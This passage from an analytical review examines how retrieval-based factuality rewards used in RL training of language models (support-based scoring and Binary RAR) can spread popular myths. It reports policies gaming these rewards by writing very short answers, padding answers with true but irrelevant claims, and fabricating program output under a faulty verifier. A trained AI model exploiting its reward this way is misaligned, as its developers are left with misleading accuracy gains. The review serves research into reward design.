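A model doesn't have to choose between the myth and the correction, because it can leave the subject out. Suppose an answer has $T$ claims, $F$ of them supported, and the verifier would support one further claim with probability $q$. Adding the claim changes the first part of the reward from $F/(T+1)$ to an average of $(F+q)/(T+2)$. This is an increase only if

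$$q > \frac{F}{T+1}$$

With 14 of 19 claims supported, the threshold is 14/20, or 0.70. The correction's 60% chance of support is below that threshold, and the myth's 90% chance is above it.

| Answer | Average reward for support |
|---|---|
| Adds the myth | 14.9/21 = 0.710 |
| Leaves the subject out | 14/20 = 0.700 |
| Adds the correction | 14.6/21 = 0.695 |

The threshold rises as the policy improves. If the starting model has 9 of 19 claims supported, the threshold is 0.45, and adding the correction increases the reward. A true claim that few pages confirm can therefore raise the reward early in training and lower it later.

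These differences are small enough for the preference term to reverse them. With $\mu = 0.1$, the correction would earn as much as the myth if including it made the judge prefer the answer about 14 percentage points more often. In the Meta run, however, the judge was the starting model, which might have learned the myth.

Widely repeated facts nearly always pass the threshold, whether or not the user asked for them. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked their model who Leon Wildes was. It identified him as an immigration attorney, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. The version that also rewarded detail had the highest precision, partly because it added general statements that were true but less relevant. This padding is mostly accurate, but it introduces errors when the well-known "fact"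 about a subject is a myth.

### A run that penalizes contradictions

Chen, Asai and colleagues designed Binary RAR partly to avoid such padding. It gives an answer the full reward if no retrieved page contradicts it, and no reward otherwise. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and compared Binary RAR with their own version of VeriScore, a support-based reward. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. In AlpacaEval, a language model compares the trained model's answers with those of a reference model. PopQA consists of short questions about people, places and works, and GPQA of graduate-level science questions.

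| Measure | Before training | Support-based reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong short answers, with "I don't know" allowed | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 54.7% | 42.2% | 53.9% |
| Correct answers on PopQA when the model had to answer | 20.2% | 19.6% | 20.6% |
| Correct answers on GPQA when the model had to answer | 48.2% | 47.7% | 48.8% |

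Binary RAR did better than the support-based version on every row. The comparison may overstate its advantage, because the support-based version apparently lacked the preference term that had kept Meta's model from padding its answers. Win rates in the Meta experiments also fell without that term.

The short questions have answer keys, so the drop in wrong answers on them reflects truth and not just agreement with web pages. The drop came mainly from the model declining to answer, which it did on 55.2% of the PopQA questions and 27.5% of the GPQA questions after training. When it had to answer, its accuracy hardly changed. Similarly, the average number of claims in biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. The training mostly taught the model to leave out things it was unsure of, which won't remove a myth that it states with confidence.

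A later comparison found smaller gains. *Only Say What You Know* trained four models with each reward and scored them with VeriScore's combined measure of precision and recall. Both rewards raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by about 6.5 points and Qwen3-14B's by one to two points, and changed the scores of the two smaller Qwen3 models by less than a point. This measure counts the number of supported claims as well as their share of all claims, so a model gains less from making fewer claims.

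### What each reward does with a myth and its correction

Binary RAR's prompt instructs the verifier to score an answer 1 if the documents fully support it or if it includes information they neither contain nor contradict, and 0 if they clearly contradict it. The prompt includes the line "Omitting information is not a factual error." The table applies this rule and VeriScore's rule to the Einstein pair, assuming the verifier reads the pages correctly and finds no contradiction elsewhere in the answer.

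| Retrieved pages on the subject | Support-based: myth | Support-based: correction | Binary RAR: myth | Binary RAR: correction | Binary RAR: subject left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only repeat the myth | Credit | No credit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only give the correct marks | No credit | Credit | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Contain both versions | No credit | No credit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Don't mention his marks | No credit | No credit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

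When the pages only repeat the myth, a support-based reward and Binary RAR both score the myth above the correction. The support-based reward can also score an answer higher for including the myth than for leaving the subject out, which Binary RAR never does.

The myth can still become more common under Binary RAR. Suppose the starting model gives the myth in 25% of its answers, the correction in 50%, and neither in 25%. If the retrieved pages always contradict the correction and never the other two, training with a very small $\beta$ eventually removes the correction and leaves the other two at 50% each. The myth's share doubles even though it never receives a higher reward than an answer that gives neither.

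Binary RAR can also discourage a correction much more strongly than a support-based reward does. In an answer with twenty claims, one unsupported claim lowers the reward by 1/21 of a point under $F/(T+1)$, while one contradicted claim lowers it by a full point under Binary RAR. The correction doesn't lower the reward if the verifier would have found a contradiction elsewhere anyway. But Binary RAR doesn't penalize an obscure truth just because no page confirms it, so it is better for accurate details that the web barely covers.

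The policy can also score well on either kind of reward without becoming more informative. Chen, Asai and colleagues tested different KL weights and found that with $\beta = 0.001$ the policy exploited Binary RAR by writing very short answers, while $\beta = 0.003$ prevented this. When they rewarded the share of claims that the pages didn't contradict in another test, the policy produced accurate but less relevant statements.

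They stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of ten tests of general ability, and most runs lasted about 2,000 steps. None of the tests specifically measures belief in popular misconceptions, so training could have continued while the model repeated a myth more and more often, as long as it still followed instructions, did mathematics and wrote code.

### Why overall accuracy can rise while a myth spreads

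Most claims in a model's answers aren't myths. Many training questions in the Meta run, such as those about lens coatings and DNS resolvers, are unlikely to elicit popular myths. On most subjects, the claims that web pages repeat are true, so a policy that learns to prefer widely repeated claims will usually become more accurate.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with one claim each and gets each question right 75% of the time. On 98 of them, the verifier supports the truth 60% of the time and the falsehood 5% of the time. On the other two, it supports the truth just as often but supports a myth 90% of the time. At the optimum for $\beta = 0.1$, accuracy rises to over 99% on the 98 ordinary questions and falls to 13% on the two myth questions. Overall accuracy still rises from 75% to about 98%, so a developer looking only at the total would see a very successful run and miss the drop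 on the myth questions.

The starting model may also be more accurate than the web pages. If it seldom states a myth, GRPO rarely rewards that myth, and early stopping leaves little time for those rare rewards to add up.

Experiments in mathematics and programming suggest when verifier errors cause greater harm. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add and subtract long decimals, using a verifier with deliberately planted errors. Random errors delayed learning but barely affected final performance. When the verifier instead accepted any answer containing a chosen word, the result depended on the word. Gupta and Joshi report accuracy of 85.6% with a correct verifier, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python".

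Egashira and colleagues found that the models learned not only the words but also behaviour that went with them. With "Certainly", the model added a polite opening to mostly correct arithmetic, but with "python" it wrote something resembling a program and made up the output. The damage depended largely on how often the rewarded behaviour occurred at the start and whether it tended to go with right or wrong answers. Rare behaviours that went with wrong answers tended to disappear.

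A myth is harder to exploit than a word that is rewarded in any answer. "Einstein failed mathematics" would not be rewarded in an answer about lens coatings, so a collapse across all subjects is unlikely. But a policy might learn the broader habit of giving the best-known version of any story, as it learned a whole style from the word "python". This is speculation, since the arithmetic experiments had nothing comparable to popularity on the web.

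Rewarding an error does not necessarily make it more common. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied faulty tests that accepted some incorrect short programs. These errors were specific to particular tasks, as a myth is specific to particular questions. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the faulty tests inflated the training reward by about eight points, but accuracy on separate tasks hardly changed, and the wrongly accepted code didn't become more common over 800 steps.

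Zhu and Kang, also in the survey, got a less reassuring result when they replaced correct answers in mathematics training with wrong ones that the model tended to give. Such answers resemble a myth that the model has learned from the same web that the verifier searches. Average accuracy was 1.5 points lower than with correct answers when 10% of the answers were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. A method for correcting random errors didn't help, even when the researchers gave it the true error rate.

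### Whether anyone has observed the effect

Neither original study tested models on popular misconceptions before and after training. The Meta study's six question sets measure support from Google results, and the factual tests for Binary RAR cover biographies and other entries about people and things, short facts, and graduate-level science.

The closest test is the TruthfulQA comparison by Amatya and colleagues, in which a short run with Meta's reward made no clear difference. Researchers do not seem to have published such a test for a full-length run. The claim that these rewards spread myths is therefore a prediction based on how they work, not an observed result. Experiments on search agents offer only indirect support. In EchoSpec's tests, rewarding exact matches usually, but not always, made agents slightly more likely to adopt copied errors.

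Researchers could easily test this prediction by measuring how often the verifier supports each side of a set of matched pairs, training the model, and checking whether myths with a positive reward gap became more common in its answers than those without one. Repeating the training with several values of $\beta$ and several stopping points would show whether the formula above gives the right order of magnitude. A control run with primary sources as evidence would separate the effect of false pages from other effects of training, such as shorter answers.

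### Checking the model's own claims in advance

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from the Chinese technology company Baidu, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoid searching during training. They have the starting model answer each question eight times, extract its claims, and check them against a copy of Wikipedia. They remove duplicates and less important claims from the supported ones and use those that remain as a checklist for that question. Much of the reward depends on how many checklist items a new answer states and how many it contradicts. A small model trained on the supported and refuted claims scores the rest of the answer.

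This excludes much of the web, including motivational blogs and content farms, but errors that Wikipedia shares with the starting model remain. For example, "Brazilian aardvark" could once have become an item on such a list, and an answer denying the nickname would then have lost reward.

But a checklist exists before training starts, so people could search it for known myths and replace them. This is much harder when the verifier runs new searches for every answer. However, the checklist can only contain claims that the starting model made in one of its eight attempts, so someone else would have to supply any correction the model never mentioned.

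A source filter, which changes the search results instead, reverses the incentive only if it brings the myth's rate of support below the correction's.

### From a model's answer back to the web

A model that repeats a myth could produce some of the evidence that a verifier later uses to reward the next model for repeating it. This would happen if training made the myth more common in answers, people published some of those answers, a search returned the new pages, and a verifier counted them as support.

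*RAG Collapse* (2026) simulates part of this loop by giving each language model references that it had written from its own earlier answer. At the start of one experiment, 22% of pairs of answers to the same prompt were paraphrases of each other. The answers began to converge almost as soon as the sources included a single self-written reference. The models also cited their own texts more often than the original references, even after the researchers controlled for quality. The convergence shows that a model's output can influence its later answers through search. But it measures how similar the answers are, not whether they are true, and no model received further training.

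Yu and colleagues also warn of a self-reinforcing decline in the quality of web evidence, but their experiment added synthetic pages to a search collection and did not trace the effects past the answers. Nobody seems to have followed a false claim from a trained model's answer to a published page and then into the reward of a later model, so the complete loop is still an inference from studies of its separate parts.

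Successive training runs can strengthen a myth even if the web stays the same. Each new run normally measures the KL penalty from the latest model, so the penalty no longer counts the shift from the previous run. In the twenty-claim example with $\beta = 0.1$, one complete run raises the myth's share from 25% to 28%. Ten such runs in a row would raise it to 58%, the same as one run with $\beta = 0.01$.

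The loop through the web could also favour the truth. Suppose nine out of ten existing pages about Einstein's schooldays repeat the myth, while a model repeats it in only 28% of its answers and gives the correct marks in the rest. If people publish a random selection of those answers, most of the new pages will carry the correction, and later searches will find more support for it. Published answers would increase the myth's share of pages only if the model repeated it more often than existing pages do, or if people were more likely to publish answers that contained it.
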